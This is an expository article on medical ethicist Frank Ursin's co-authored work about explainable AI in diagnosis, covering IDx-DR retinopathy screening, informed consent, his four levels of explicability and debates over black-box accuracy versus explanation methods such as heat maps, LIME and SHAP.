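# Frank Ursin on explainable AI, trust and the ethics of clinical use

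## Ursin's work and the dispute over black-box medicine

Frank Ursin is a medical ethicist at Hannover Medical School in Germany. He writes, nearly always with co-authors, about artificial intelligence (AI) in diagnosis, particularly what doctors and patients must understand about a system before a doctor uses it. Ethicists disagree about whether a doctor may use a system that reads scans more accurately than the doctor does if nobody can explain why it gave a particular result. They also disagree about what the doctor must tell the patient. In their papers, Ursin and his co-authors try to develop a middle position.

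A device already on the market comes close to this case. IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A health worker with little training photographs the eye with a retinal camera. The software analyses the images and, without a doctor checking the result first, recommends either seeing an eye specialist or repeating the test in twelve months. The US Food and Drug Administration allowed it onto the market in 2018, making it the first device authorised to give a screening decision on its own. In *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, Ursin, Timmermann and colleagues (2021) report a sensitivity of 87.2% (the share of people with the disease whom the test catches) and a specificity of 90.7% (the share of people without it whom the test clears). Those figures alone do not show that the device is better than an eye doctor. As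 in the imagined case, the device does not explain its recommendation. Ursin and colleagues note that a doctor who relies on IDx-DR therefore cannot give a patient reasons the way a radiologist can, by pointing to an area of the X-ray and saying what is abnormal about it.

### Career and main papers

Ursin came to the subject from the humanities. He studied ancient history, journalism and philosophy at Leipzig and took his doctorate at Halle in 2016 with a thesis in ancient history. According to Hannover Medical School's *Academic career*, he started at the University of Ulm in July 2016 and in his present post in October 2021. In October 2025 he completed his habilitation, the German qualification for independent university teaching. Hannover Medical School gives the title of his habilitation thesis as *Ethical challenges of diagnostics with artificial intelligence*. Its subtitle names informed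 consent and explicability, Ursin's umbrella term for everything that makes an AI system less opaque. His papers from 2021 to 2023 address the same two themes.

Up to 2020, Ursin's peer-reviewed research articles were all historical, on subjects such as chemical peels in antiquity and the town physicians of Ulm, according to Hannover Medical School's *Publications* (2026). He began publishing on AI in 2021 and has set out his position in four papers. The 2021 paper on retinopathy argues that doctors who don't disclose the use of AI may be deceiving the patient, and it includes a checklist of what to disclose. In 2022, Ursin, Cristian Timmermann and Florian Steger argued that medical ethics does not need explicability as a fifth principle, because the four established principles of respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice already cover the reasons for wanting it.

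In *Levels of explicability for medical artificial intelligence*, Ursin, Lindner and colleagues (2023) give the fullest account of what doctors should tell patients. They argue that the use of AI must always be disclosed, and that how much more doctors should explain, on a scale of four levels, depends on the patient's wishes and what is at stake in the decision. In the fourth paper, *Trust and Artificial Intelligence in the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, Buhr, Onder and colleagues (2025) argue that trust requires attitudes that nobody can meaningfully take towards an AI system, so research should focus on how AI changes the trust between doctor and patient. They still count opaque algorithms and a lack of explicability among the things that make this trust harder to establish.

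Ursin led a Hannover project called "My doctor, AI and I", which produced a set of recommendations, Ursin, Salloch and Rudra's *Handlungsempfehlungen aus dem Zukunftsdiskurs „Mein Doktor, die KI und ich“*. A cartoon in Hannover Medical School's *Artificial intelligence poses new challenges for doctor-patient relationships* shows AI as an "omniscient colleague", with a caption warning doctors against seeing it that way. Since 2025, Ursin has also co-written papers on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The papers on consent and explicability, however, take their examples from systems that classify images, and their claims fit those systems best.

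### Whose view the joint papers give

Ursin wrote all four papers with co-authors, and his list of works up to July 2026 contains no peer-reviewed article on AI that he wrote alone. His only single-author works on medical AI are his habilitation thesis and a book review.

Two of the papers include statements of who did what. Ursin wrote the original draft of the retinopathy paper, though all four authors planned it and analysed the literature together. He also wrote the first draft of the 2023 paper, but three of his co-authors each wrote a section. Sabine Salloch, who heads the Hannover institute, wrote about the requirements of consent. Felix Lindner, a computer scientist, wrote about methods for explaining AI, and Timo Ropinski, who works on visual computing, wrote about their use in radiology. Timmermann contributed to every section. The argument that leads from kinds of opacity to levels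 of explicability can therefore most safely be credited to Ursin. The account of consent is primarily Salloch's, and verdicts on what a given technical method can explain are primarily Lindner's or Ropinski's, though all five authors approved the whole paper.

The papers differ on voluntariness. In 2021 Ursin and his co-authors linked the right to a second opinion from a trained physician, an item on their checklist, to the voluntariness of the patient's decision. In her section of the 2023 paper, Salloch treats voluntariness as much the same with AI as in ordinary care. Either Ursin changed his mind or he and Salloch weigh the matter differently, but the papers don't show which.

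A claim that recurs in the three papers from 2021 to 2023 could as easily be Timmermann's as Ursin's, since Timmermann co-wrote all of them. The trust paper offers even less evidence of who contributed what. Eike Buhr is listed first of its four authors and Ursin last, a position that often goes to the senior author in medicine but usually means little in philosophy. When the same four continued the argument in a conference paper, Onder, Rudra and colleagues' *Trust Over Time*, Orhan Onder was listed first and Buhr last. The cautious reading is that Ursin endorses the argument about trust, but there is no sign that he is its main author.

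### Black boxes and opacity

In this debate, a black box is an AI system whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. They can see the X-ray that goes in and the diagnosis that comes out, but not what happens in between. Opacity is a broader term for any lack of understanding of an AI system, and Ursin and colleagues take three causes of it from a 2016 account by the researcher Jenna Burrell. First, a company may keep its code secret to protect a competitive advantage. Second, most doctors and patients cannot read code, so publishing it would not help them. Third, an algorithm used on a real task can be so complex that its own programmers lose track of how it operates, partly because whole teams build such systems from many components.

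These causes have different remedies. Regulators can require a company to disclose secret code, or auditors can test the system with or without the company's cooperation. The 2023 paper recommends addressing technical illiteracy by teaching computational thinking at all levels of education, but this would take too long to help current patients. Only complexity calls for explainable AI, a set of techniques that aim to show why a system produced an output.

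Burrell's account concerns the sources of opacity. Ursin and colleagues combine it with a 2018 analysis by Ferretti and co-authors, who sorted opacity by what a person doesn't know: that an AI system is in use, how such systems work in general, how this one works, or why it gave a particular result. Even a doctor may not know that AI is in use, for example after mistaking archive software with built-in AI for the conventional software hospitals use to store and display scans. Each of the four levels of explicability in the 2023 paper addresses one of these four kinds of ignorance.

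### Informed consent

Informed consent is a patient's voluntary agreement to a procedure, on the basis of adequate information and understanding. Salloch's section builds on a framework that Ruth Faden and colleagues published in 1986, which has five elements:

- disclosure: the doctor gives the patient the relevant information;
- comprehension: the patient understands it;
- competence: the patient is capable of making a decision of this kind;
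- voluntariness: the patient decides free of control by others;
- the consent itself: the patient agrees to the procedure.

According to the 2023 paper, AI mostly affects disclosure and comprehension, which serve different purposes. Disclosure prevents others from illegitimately controlling the decision, for instance by withholding facts. Comprehension ensures that patients know what they are choosing. A patient who is told "an AI read your scan" has received a disclosure but may have understood almost nothing. Even in ordinary medicine, where doctors are supposed to adapt what they say to the patient's education and grasp of medical matters, studies find that patients' understanding is often far from good.

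Ursin and colleagues give two reasons for discussing AI software with patients, even though nobody explains the scanner's electronics to them. The software is opaque, and it adds an interpretation of the image that influences the doctor's own. The influence alone would not be reason enough, because a colleague's second look at the scan also influences the doctor, and doctors do not normally ask for consent before consulting a colleague. But a colleague can give reasons when asked. The case for treating AI differently therefore rests on its opacity, and it weakens to the extent that a system can be made to show the basis for its interpretation.

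### The trade-off and the two poles

Ursin's papers start from the premise that transparent systems are not as accurate as opaque ones. If they were, there would be little dispute, since doctors could simply use the transparent ones. Hannover Medical School's *Research projects* gives this difference in accuracy as the reason explicability is crucial for diagnostic AI. The literature describes a trade-off between accuracy and opacity, which is slightly misleading because the two are supposed to rise together, and what is given up for accuracy is understanding.

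Lindner's section of the 2023 paper gives the example of a K-nearest neighbour model for detecting cancer, which stores every training image with its label, "cancer" or "not cancer". The model compares a new image with the stored ones, finds the K most similar (five, say) and outputs the majority label. If four of the five show cancer, the output is "cancer", and the doctor can show the five images as the reason. In a deep neural network, the image stimulates a first layer of artificial neurons, which pass a transformed signal to the next layer, and so on until the output. The result does not rest on a set of earlier patients that the doctor could point to. However, nearest-neighbour models are less accurate than deep networks, according to the paper.

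Ursin's papers differ in how strongly they link accuracy to opacity. According to the abstract of the 2023 paper, higher accuracy "often" comes with more opacity, while the introduction states without qualification that comprehensible algorithms perform worse. The retinopathy paper goes further, claiming that the more opaque an algorithm is, the more accurately it performs. This cannot be literally true, because a company that keeps its code secret makes its system more opaque but no more accurate. The premise can hold at most for opacity that comes from complexity. Even there, Ursin and his co-authors do not test it but rely on a 2020 article on radiology by Reyes and colleagues and a 2019 article by the philosopher Alex London, who is himself a party to the dispute they want to mediate.

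Danton Char and colleagues wrote in 2020 that medical AI must have an explainable architecture that follows the way physicians reason and ties its results directly to clinical evidence. The idea is that a diagnosis serves as a reason for the next step, and doctors are responsible for the reasons they act on. London, by contrast, holds that in medical decisions accurate results matter more than the ability to explain how a system produced them. In 2019, Elizabeth Holm defended the use of black boxes when a wrong answer does little harm relative to the value of a right one.

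The 2023 paper groups London and Holm together, but Holm's defence depends on the harm from errors being "low". In retinopathy screening, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit to an eye specialist. If a case is missed, the patient goes home with advice to return in a year, and the disease may progress in the meantime. Whether the harm is "low" therefore depends on the type of error and on whether the patient would otherwise have seen a specialist at all.

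Char's demand concerns how engineers should build a system, while London and Holm consider when a system's performance justifies its use. In their 2023 paper, Ursin and colleagues ask what a patient has to know for consent to be valid, rather than seeking a compromise between those positions. The answer varies with the patient and the decision. On this approach, a doctor may use a system that remains partly opaque, but owes the patient more explanation before surgery or chemotherapy than before a test without such consequences.

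## How much opacity Ursin accepts, and what patients must be told

In their 2021 paper on retinopathy screening, Ursin and his colleagues drew up a single checklist of what doctors should tell patients before using IDx-DR to examine their eyes. The four-level scale came two years later and made most of what doctors should explain depend on the case.

### The checklist for retinopathy screening

The checklist comes from the literature, and the authors did not try it out on patients. In January 2021 they searched two databases for work on consent and the AI diagnosis of retinopathy, and found 537 records. Only four explained how researchers had obtained consent, and none specified what patients should hear. A broader search on consent and AI produced 60 records, of which 11 named something new to disclose. From these the authors extracted eight items:

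- that an algorithm supports the decision without a doctor's oversight;
- what data go into the system and what comes out;
- how developers trained the system, and how it produces an output by learning from examples;
- the risk of a cyber-attack;
- the risk of bias;
- the risk of a false-positive or false-negative result;
- the right to a second opinion from a trained physician;
- whether and how anyone will use the patient's data beyond the diagnosis.

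The authors counted an item as new only if it followed from the use of AI and not merely from the diagnostic procedure. The item on false results arguably doesn't meet that standard, since every screening test produces them, and the authors concede that doctors make mistakes too. All three risks on the list come from one 2020 article. The authors also admit that the second opinion fits poorly with the purpose of the device, because it sends the patient straight to an eye specialist. The literature on these questions has stayed small. Crew, Reidy and colleagues (2024), in *A Narrative Review of Ethical Issues in the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, screened 1,878 papers on AI and retinopathy and kept nine, including this one.

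The first item is the most controversial. US law may not oblige doctors to mention AI unless the patient asks, but Ursin and colleagues think silence may be a form of deceit. They argue that openness about the technology respects patients' autonomy, values and preferences. The 2023 paper adds that doctors should not lie when asked, pretend that a decision came from human thought alone, or withhold what patients are likely to want to know. The point about pretence fits IDx-DR best, because a patient who has an eye photographed in a clinic and then receives a result will probably assume that a person looked at the picture.

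The authors suggest conveying the risk of false results by giving the device's sensitivity and specificity, 87.2% and 90.7%. Suppose 1,000 patients take the test and 10% of them have the disease, which here means more than mild retinopathy. The device finds about 87 of the 100 cases and misses 13. It also refers about 84 of the 900 people without the disease, so only about half of the 171 referrals are correct. A referred patient would want to know this, but cannot work it out from the two percentages without knowing how common the disease is. A doctor could therefore follow the authors' suggestion and still leave the patient with little idea of what a referral means.

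In discussing bias, Ursin and colleagues mistakenly say that the developers trained IDx-DR on a diverse population of 819 participants. Those were the people on whom Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested the system in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). They enrolled 900 patients at ten US primary care sites and obtained analysable results from 819. An outside contractor had locked the system beforehand, so it could not learn from these patients. The developers had trained its detectors on more than a million small image patches from people with and without retinopathy.

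A doctor who repeated the claim to warn patients about bias would misinform them about the training data. The trial does provide evidence of how the device performs in different groups, which is arguably more useful to a patient. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of sex, race or ethnicity on accuracy. But only 12 of the 819 participants were Asian, so the trial could show little about that group.

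### The manufacturer's reply

Michael Abràmoff, the trial's first author, is also a founder of Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR. He replied to Ursin in November 2021 with two co-authors, one of them a shareholder in the company. Their *Commentary* (Abràmoff, Mortensen and Tava, 2021) welcomes the discussion of consent but objects to the phrase "AI-aided" diagnosis. They write that the device is fully autonomous and that the company therefore accepts liability for its performance. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes this arrangement as exceptional. It also gives the manufacturer's count of more than 1,000 clinics using the device. According to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, the device is now called LumineticsCore. Ursin's checklist has no item on who is liable for a wrong result, although his 2021 paper names liability among the ethical challenges.

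Their boldest claim is that IDx-DR is "explicitly not a black box system". The trial report partly supports this. The system has separate detectors for the typical signs of the disease, such as haemorrhages and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their findings into a result. Someone with access to the detectors could check which signs they had found, which is impossible with a network that goes straight from image to diagnosis. But all the detectors except one are neural networks, and the company does not release its source code. In the trial, the system reported only whether it had detected more-than-mild retinopathy, or that the images were too poor to use.

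The reply therefore describes the engineering fairly, but the device is still a black box to the doctor and the patient. The reply does suggest that the missing explanation is partly a design choice. If the device displayed the signs it had found, a doctor could perhaps point to a spot on the image, as a radiologist does. The company also supplies an "AI facts label" with each result, listing the algorithms used, their accuracy and the evidence for them. This partly meets Ursin's checklist but does not explain why a particular patient got a referral. The reply does not correct the mistake about the 819 participants.

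### Whether explicability is a fifth principle

Ursin's paper with Timmermann and Steger is dated 2022 but appeared online in July 2021, the same month as the retinopathy paper. To find out why radiologists call for explicability, the three analysed seven white papers that radiological associations had issued between 2018 and 2020. All seven cited the opacity of AI systems. Their other reasons varied and included avoiding harm, justifying a diagnosis and building trust. The French radiologists were the strictest. They held that a doctor who cannot explain an algorithm's result to the patient must not use the algorithm, even for a second opinion.

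In 2018 Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed adding explicability to the four principles of bioethics. By this they meant that people can understand how a system works and that someone is accountable for how it works. Ursin, Timmermann and Steger answer that the four principles already cover this. A doctor who understands how a system reached its result can catch errors, which serves beneficence and non-maleficence. Respect for autonomy requires that patients understand enough to decide about treatment, and it also covers their wish to understand their own condition when no treatment exists. Justice entitles patients to reasons if an assessment denies them care they could reasonably expect. They argue that a fifth principle would add no new duty and would make it harder to see how the principles interact.

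In 2023, Jonathan Adams defended explicability as a fifth principle. He thinks critics wrongly assume that a principle must be a norm of the most general kind, which would rule out one that only serves the other four. In early versions of the four-principle approach, the principles stood between rival moral theories and practical decisions, and Adams thinks explicability can do the same. He compares it to the "mutuality principle" that Joseph DeMarco proposed in 2005, under which people should prevent conflicts between the four principles instead of merely regretting them. Such a principle is about the other four, so it cannot be derived from them.

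Adams gives the example of a model that predicts which pneumonia patients are likely to die. It rates patients with asthma as low-risk because the hospitals in its training data had treated them especially aggressively. A doctor who relied on it would send asthmatics home. Anyone who knows about lungs could spot this flaw, but the model may have others that nobody has noticed, and Adams considers it irresponsible to use the model knowing that. Ursin and his co-authors could agree, since non-maleficence already forbids taking reckless risks with patients. Adams makes a good case that explicability can count as a principle, but he does not describe a situation in which it would require something of a doctor that the other four principles do not. The dispute therefore makes little difference to what patients must be told.

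Adams's answer to another objection matters more for consent. Critics say doctors are black boxes too, because people often cannot give the real reasons for their decisions. Adams replies that others can often find those reasons in the professional norms doctors absorb during training. His reply strengthens Ursin's case for telling patients about AI but not about a colleague's second look, because it applies even when the colleague cannot say what aroused suspicion.

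In the 2022 paper, the authors conclude that clinics must not use opaque systems unless these provide "a certain degree of explicability". They leave that degree for further research to determine, so the rule could exclude IDx-DR or allow it based on its accuracy figures and a description of its training. They infer the ban from legal policies such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and read a "right to explanation" into its Article 22. If there is no such right, the ban has to rest on the ethical reasons alone.

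### What German and EU law require

By 2023 Ursin had changed his reading of the law. He and his colleagues now argued that the GDPR contains no binding right to explanation, because that right appears only in a recital, which is part of the regulation's preamble. The binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has since interpreted those words generously. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would allow them to understand and challenge the decision. The scoring company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that people can tell which of their data it used and how, and handing over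 the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. If the company invokes trade secrets, it must submit them to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

The 2023 denial therefore no longer holds for automated decisions. The Court's requirement also comes close to explainability, Ursin's fourth level, because it concerns one decision about one person. It is unclear how far the requirement applies in medicine. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023 the Court extended this to credit scores on which another company "draws strongly". A referral by IDx-DR that no doctor checks could well qualify. The rule probably doesn't cover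 decisions by a radiologist who reads the scan personally and also consults an AI system, but it might cover those of a doctor who mostly follows the system.

German medical law applies whether or not a decision is automated. Under the Civil Code, doctors must explain the nature, risks and suitability of a procedure in terms the patient can follow, and must mention alternatives. Patients can expressly decline this information.

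The EU's AI Act will add further duties, but later than planned. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. Medical devices that contain AI remain in the high-risk category, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, but its duties will apply to them from August 2028 instead of August 2027. However, a proposed revision of the medical device rules would take these devices out of the Act's default high-risk requirements, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU.

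### The four levels

The 2023 paper also attaches a duty to each of the four levels.

| Level | Question | Opacity it counters | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure | Did the doctor use AI? | Not knowing that AI is in use | Not to deceive the patient |
| 2. Intelligibility | How do AI systems work in general? | Not understanding the technology | To communicate its general risks |
| 3. Interpretability | How does this system work? | Not understanding this system | To identify its risks for individuals and groups |
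| 4. Explainability | Why did it give this output? | Not knowing the reasons for a result | To be prepared to challenge or defend the decision |

In retinopathy screening, a patient at level 1 learns that software judges the photograph. At level 2, the patient also learns that such software learns patterns from examples and can inherit biases from them, and that people tend to favour a machine's answer. Level 3 covers the limits of the particular device. For example, the trial did not assess how well IDx-DR detects other eye diseases, and the system did not flag six participants with a possible sign of glaucoma. A patient with a negative result should know that it concerns only retinopathy. At level 4, the patient would learn the reason for their own referral.

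The 2021 checklist does not include that reason. The 2023 paper adds a more demanding level but makes most of the earlier items optional. Its rule that only disclosure is always owed is unclear, because the authors also write that doctors must disclose the range of outputs a system can give and warn patients affected by its weaknesses. Both duties belong to level 3. The authors also derive a duty to communicate general risks, which belong to level 2, from the German Civil Code. A doctor who follows the whole paper will therefore usually have to tell patients more than the fact that AI was used.

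How much further the doctor should go depends partly on what the patient wants. Patients have a right not to know, but they have to invoke it, so the doctor should ask how much they want to hear. Patients can also skip levels. Someone who knows a lot about health and little about technology may want the reasons for a diagnosis without a lesson on machine learning. Scarce time sets an upper limit, since a long explanation to one patient may leave less time for others.

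The amount of explanation also depends on what is at stake, which Ursin and colleagues judge by how invasive the treatment is, whether it is reversible, and whether it may reduce quality of life. If a system diagnoses lung cancer from an X-ray and the result points to surgery or chemotherapy, the highest level of explanation is appropriate. If a system estimates a person's age from an X-ray, disclosure is enough, because nothing invasive or irreversible follows.

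These criteria work well when a result leads to treatment, but less well when it leads to none. In the example of 1,000 patients, the device wrongly clears 13 people. They receive no surgery or drugs, so the first two criteria require little explanation, yet their disease may progress towards blindness before the next test. The criteria have a similar weakness in the age example. If an authority used the estimate to decide whether a young asylum seeker counts as a minor, a great deal would depend on it without any medical treatment. Ursin's criteria would be more convincing if they also included the harm that a wrong result can do.

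### High-stakes use without an explanation

Suppose the most accurate system for reading the lung X-ray cannot show why it suspects cancer. The highest level of explicability is appropriate, but nobody can provide it. Ursin and colleagues do not say whether the doctor may use the system.

They write that doctors "should be able to offer" all the levels beyond disclosure, but need not provide all of them in every case. On a strict reading, the doctor must be able to provide every level, because the patient may ask for any of them. A system that cannot reach level 4 would then be unusable for the cancer patient, and even for estimating age, since that patient might ask for reasons too. On a looser reading, offering every level is something to aim for. The doctor explains as much as the system allows, admits that nobody knows why it gave this result, and lets the patient decide. The looser reading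 fits better with the paper's focus on consent, because a patient who knows that the reasons are missing can take that into account.

The strict reading has some support. The authors expect critics to call their demands unfeasible, and respond that medicine should hold its established practices to the same standard rather than lower that standard for AI. But they never say that a doctor must give up a more accurate system, and a rule that could lead to deaths would need an explicit defence. The looser reading also suits their aim of mediating between Char and London, since the strict one would largely put them on Char's side.

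They may have left the question open because they did not expect it to arise. The technical part of the paper presents several methods, including heat maps, as ways to reach level 4 even with deep neural networks. So how much opacity Ursin can accept in a case like lung cancer depends on whether these methods really explain a result.

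## Whether accuracy or after-the-fact explanation is enough

London would let a doctor use a lung-cancer system that cannot give its reasons, provided that researchers have tested it properly. He argues that medicine rarely has the near-complete knowledge of causes that lets engineers explain their bridges. An engineer can say what loads a bridge must bear and why its arch will bear them, so outsiders can judge the decision. London finds this ideal attractive, and people expect doctors, and therefore machines that advise doctors, to meet it.

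Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Treatments based on plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They had higher rates of cancer and death than the control group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

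London concludes that in medicine, evidence from testing that something works is often firmer than the theory meant to explain it. Choosing a less accurate system because people can understand how it works exposes patients to missed diagnoses and needless tests. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" when there is no assurance that other benefits offset these risks.

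London also responds to the case of the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk because hospitals had treated them aggressively. In his view, the model correctly predicted who was likely to die under the usual care and would mislead only a hospital that used it to decide who needed care. He would therefore restrict each system to the tasks for which researchers have validated it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. This is sensible, but someone must first notice that the two tasks differ, which is easier when people can see how a model treats asthma.

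London's conditions for use are that researchers test a system on several data sets from different settings, then compare it with standard care in trials that measure clinically important outcomes, and that hospitals keep auditing it afterwards. He cites the IDx-DR trial here, although it measured how well the device detected disease, not whether patients kept their sight.

The comparison with lithium is imperfect. A doctor cannot explain how lithium works but can justify prescribing it, because the patient has bipolar disorder and trials show that the drug helps. With an opaque diagnostic system, the diagnosis itself lacks a reason. To cover that case, London has to compare the system with the doctor's own judgement, which he considers just as opaque.

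Holm, a materials scientist, uses online advertising to illustrate her condition that errors must do little harm, since an unwanted advert does almost no damage. Detecting lung cancer does not meet this condition, because a missed tumour can be fatal and a false alarm can lead to surgery.

The 2023 paper quotes only this condition, but Holm gives two other reasons to use black boxes. They can inspire new research, and people should use them when they produce the best results available, even if errors have serious consequences. Her example of the second is detecting cancer in medical images. Holm is therefore closer to London than the quoted condition suggests. She adds that AI for reading mammograms is uncontroversial partly because a doctor checks the answer, a safeguard that IDx-DR lacks.

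### Using a system and telling the patient about it

A hospital could follow both London and the four levels, because London is concerned with whether to use a system and the levels mostly concern what patients are told. It would choose the lung system based on its trial results, then tell patients about its error rates, its limits and the lack of reasons for its findings. London's conditions would help, since a doctor cannot describe a system's limits unless somebody has measured them. Ursin and his co-authors would still see the missing reason as a loss to a patient who faces surgery, while London doubts that it is worth much, because a pattern in the data may have nothing to do with what causes the disease.

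The 2022 paper would allow opaque systems in clinics only if they provide some degree of explicability. This conflicts more sharply with London's view, because he rejects any blanket requirement that medical AI be explainable. He could accept the paper's rule if accuracy figures were enough to satisfy it, but not if a system had to give reasons for each result.

Suppose an opaque system finds 95 of every 100 lung cancers and an explainable one finds 90, with the same number of false alarms. A rule that excludes the opaque system leaves five more cancers undetected. Anyone defending the strict rule as a way to prevent harm would have to show that doctors catch enough of the explainable system's mistakes to make up for those five. The 2022 paper offers no evidence on this.

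### The double-standard objection

London develops the objection that doctors are black boxes too. He describes clinical judgement as the work of another neural network in the clinician's head, which others often cannot inspect. On this view, demanding reasons from a machine but not from a doctor looks like a double standard.

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making*, accept part of this objection. They distinguish absolute explainability, the view that AI must be explainable whatever the alternatives, from relative explainability, which measures AI against the explanations doctors actually give. Doctors rarely work through every possible diagnosis. They use heuristics, shortcuts that ignore some of the information, which are accepted in medicine because time is short and the results are reliable enough. Measuring AI against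 an ideal diagnosis that no doctor achieves would therefore be unfair.

However, Kempt and his co-authors argue that holding AI to a higher standard than doctors is justified. A doctor chooses to use a shortcut and can take responsibility for that choice. An AI system, they argue, usually supplies the data on which the doctor bases the diagnosis, so the doctor cannot plausibly opt out. They do not regard the higher standard as a double standard, because it reflects this difference in responsibility. The argument fits IDx-DR better than a system that offers a second opinion, since a radiologist who has read the scan can overrule the software.

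Kempt and colleagues propose that certification meet most of this higher standard. A regulator would certify a system for its accuracy and reliability, as it approves a drug for its observed effects, and doctors could rely on that certificate. In the clinic, doctors and patients would need what the proposal calls interpretability, which is enough information to weigh risks and benefits, comparable to the leaflet in a packet of medicine. This overlaps with Ursin's third level, but it would not include the reason the system flagged a particular X-ray. On Kempt and colleagues' view, a patient with suspected lung cancer could give valid consent without that reason.

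In the 2023 paper, Ursin and colleagues take the comparison with doctors in the opposite direction and would raise the standard for established practice. They give the example of dermatology, where image collections contain too few pictures of darker skin, so models trained on them perform poorly for patients with darker skin. The problem predates the software, since the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to classify skin types, also fails to capture the variation among darker skins.

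This is a good reason to ask more of medicine where a higher standard is achievable, as with data quality. It applies less to individual judgements, because no reform will make an experienced doctor fully aware of what prompted a suspicion. It also does not address London's concern that patients would be worse off in the meantime if hospitals rejected a more accurate system.

### How the methods explain an image

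Lindner's section of the 2023 paper describes five methods, which differ in what they reveal about a system that labels a lung X-ray "cancer".

The nearest-neighbour model needs no separate explanation, because the doctor can show the patient the stored X-rays that determined the result. The other four methods can be applied to a deep neural network after training.

Feature visualisation generates artificial images that activate a chosen neuron or layer as strongly as possible. If the image for one neuron is full of edges, that neuron probably responds to edges, such as the outline of a rib. These images indicate what parts of the network respond to, but they provide no information about a particular patient's X-ray.

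Prototypes are typical images from the training data. Running the network on a few of them gives an overview of its behaviour. To explain a single result, the doctor shows the prototype that most resembles the patient's X-ray among those the network gives the same label. The prototype only illustrates the result, unlike the similar images in a nearest-neighbour explanation, which determine it. The network may therefore have responded to something the two X-rays do not share.

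A counterfactual shows what would have changed the result. If greying out a shadow in the left lung changes the result from "cancer" to "no cancer", the shadow contributed to the original result.

Feature attribution gives each region of the image a value for how strongly it counts for or against the result. LIME hides different patches in many copies of the X-ray, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula that approximates the network for similar images. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a gain among the players who produced it. Suppose an X-ray contains a shadow and a pen mark. The network puts the probability of cancer at 10% with both hidden, 50% with only the shadow visible, 30% with only the pen mark visible, and 90% with both visible. Revealing the shadow adds 40 points if the pen mark is hidden and 60 if it is visible, so SHAP gives the shadow the average,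 50. The pen mark adds 20 or 40, so it gets 30. The two values add up to the whole rise from 10% to 90%. With more regions, SHAP averages over every order in which they could be revealed, or estimates that average. Heat maps, also called saliency maps, display such values as colours over the image.

According to a table in the 2023 paper, the methods meet these levels:

| Method | Intelligibility | Interpretability | Explainability |
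|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feature visualisation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prototypes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactuals | No | No | Yes |
| Feature attribution | No | No | Yes |

The table's entry for feature visualisation contradicts the text, where Lindner writes that the method does not explain why a specific image was classified as cancer. The text is right, because a picture of what activates a neuron is the same for every patient. The mistake may come from the classification by Graziani and co-authors that the table follows.

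The authors admit that common heat maps are often too blurry to locate anything precisely. Ropinski's section describes a remedy that researchers tried on mammograms. They digitally replaced diseased tissue with healthy tissue and vice versa, measured how the network's score changed, and used the difference to make a sharper map.

### The hip-fracture study

Heat maps also contain no words. To show what words can add, Ropinski cites *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence* (2018), by Gale, Carneiro and colleagues. They worked with a network that detects hip fractures on X-rays about as well as a radiologist, and added a second network that writes a sentence about each image, giving the fracture's location and how far the bone has shifted.

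Five doctors then rated explanations for 30 fractures from 1 to 10. They were to imagine that each diagnosis came from an unknown and untrusted source. Heat maps alone scored 4.4 on average, sentences alone 7.0, and both together 8.8. The 2023 paper's inference that explanations should not be only visual is fair as a conclusion about what these doctors liked.

A radiologist reviewed 200 cases and found that the sentences described the character of the fracture properly in 98% of them, against 78% for the original radiology reports. The original reports were better on location, at 99% against 90%, although the paper reports that the sentences were better on both type and location. The same radiologist had written the descriptions used to train the second network.

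A more serious problem is that the sentences do not come from the network that makes the diagnosis. Gale and colleagues left that network unchanged and trained the second one to turn the first's image features into the radiologist's terms. The second network never receives the diagnosis, so nothing in the design guarantees that its sentences agree with it. The sentences also mention details, such as the degree of displacement, that the first network was never trained to distinguish. Gale and colleagues suppose that it picked these up while learning to detect fractures. Even if it did, a network can contain information that doesn't affect its result. A sentence can therefore describe the fracture correctly and still be wrong about why the network detected it.

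The study also does not show that explanations improve decisions, because the doctors rated explanations and made no diagnoses. All 30 X-rays showed real fractures, so the test could not show whether an explanation would have exposed a false alarm. For X-rays without a fracture, the second network learned a single fixed sentence saying that none was found, so a patient whose fracture the system missed might get that sentence with no reason given.

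Gale and his co-authors defend after-the-fact explanations by pointing out that human explanations are also often constructed afterwards and may not reflect how the decision was made. Doctors still find them useful because they can compare the description with the image. That is true, but the comparison only lets doctors check the diagnosis, and they learn nothing from it about how the network reached it.

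### Whether the explanation is true of the model

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm, and that developers should instead build models that people can interpret from the start. LIME, for example, explains a network with a simple formula that imitates it. If the formula matched the network everywhere, it would be just as complicated and explain nothing. Because it is simpler, it must be wrong in some cases, and the doctor cannot tell whether this patient is one of them.

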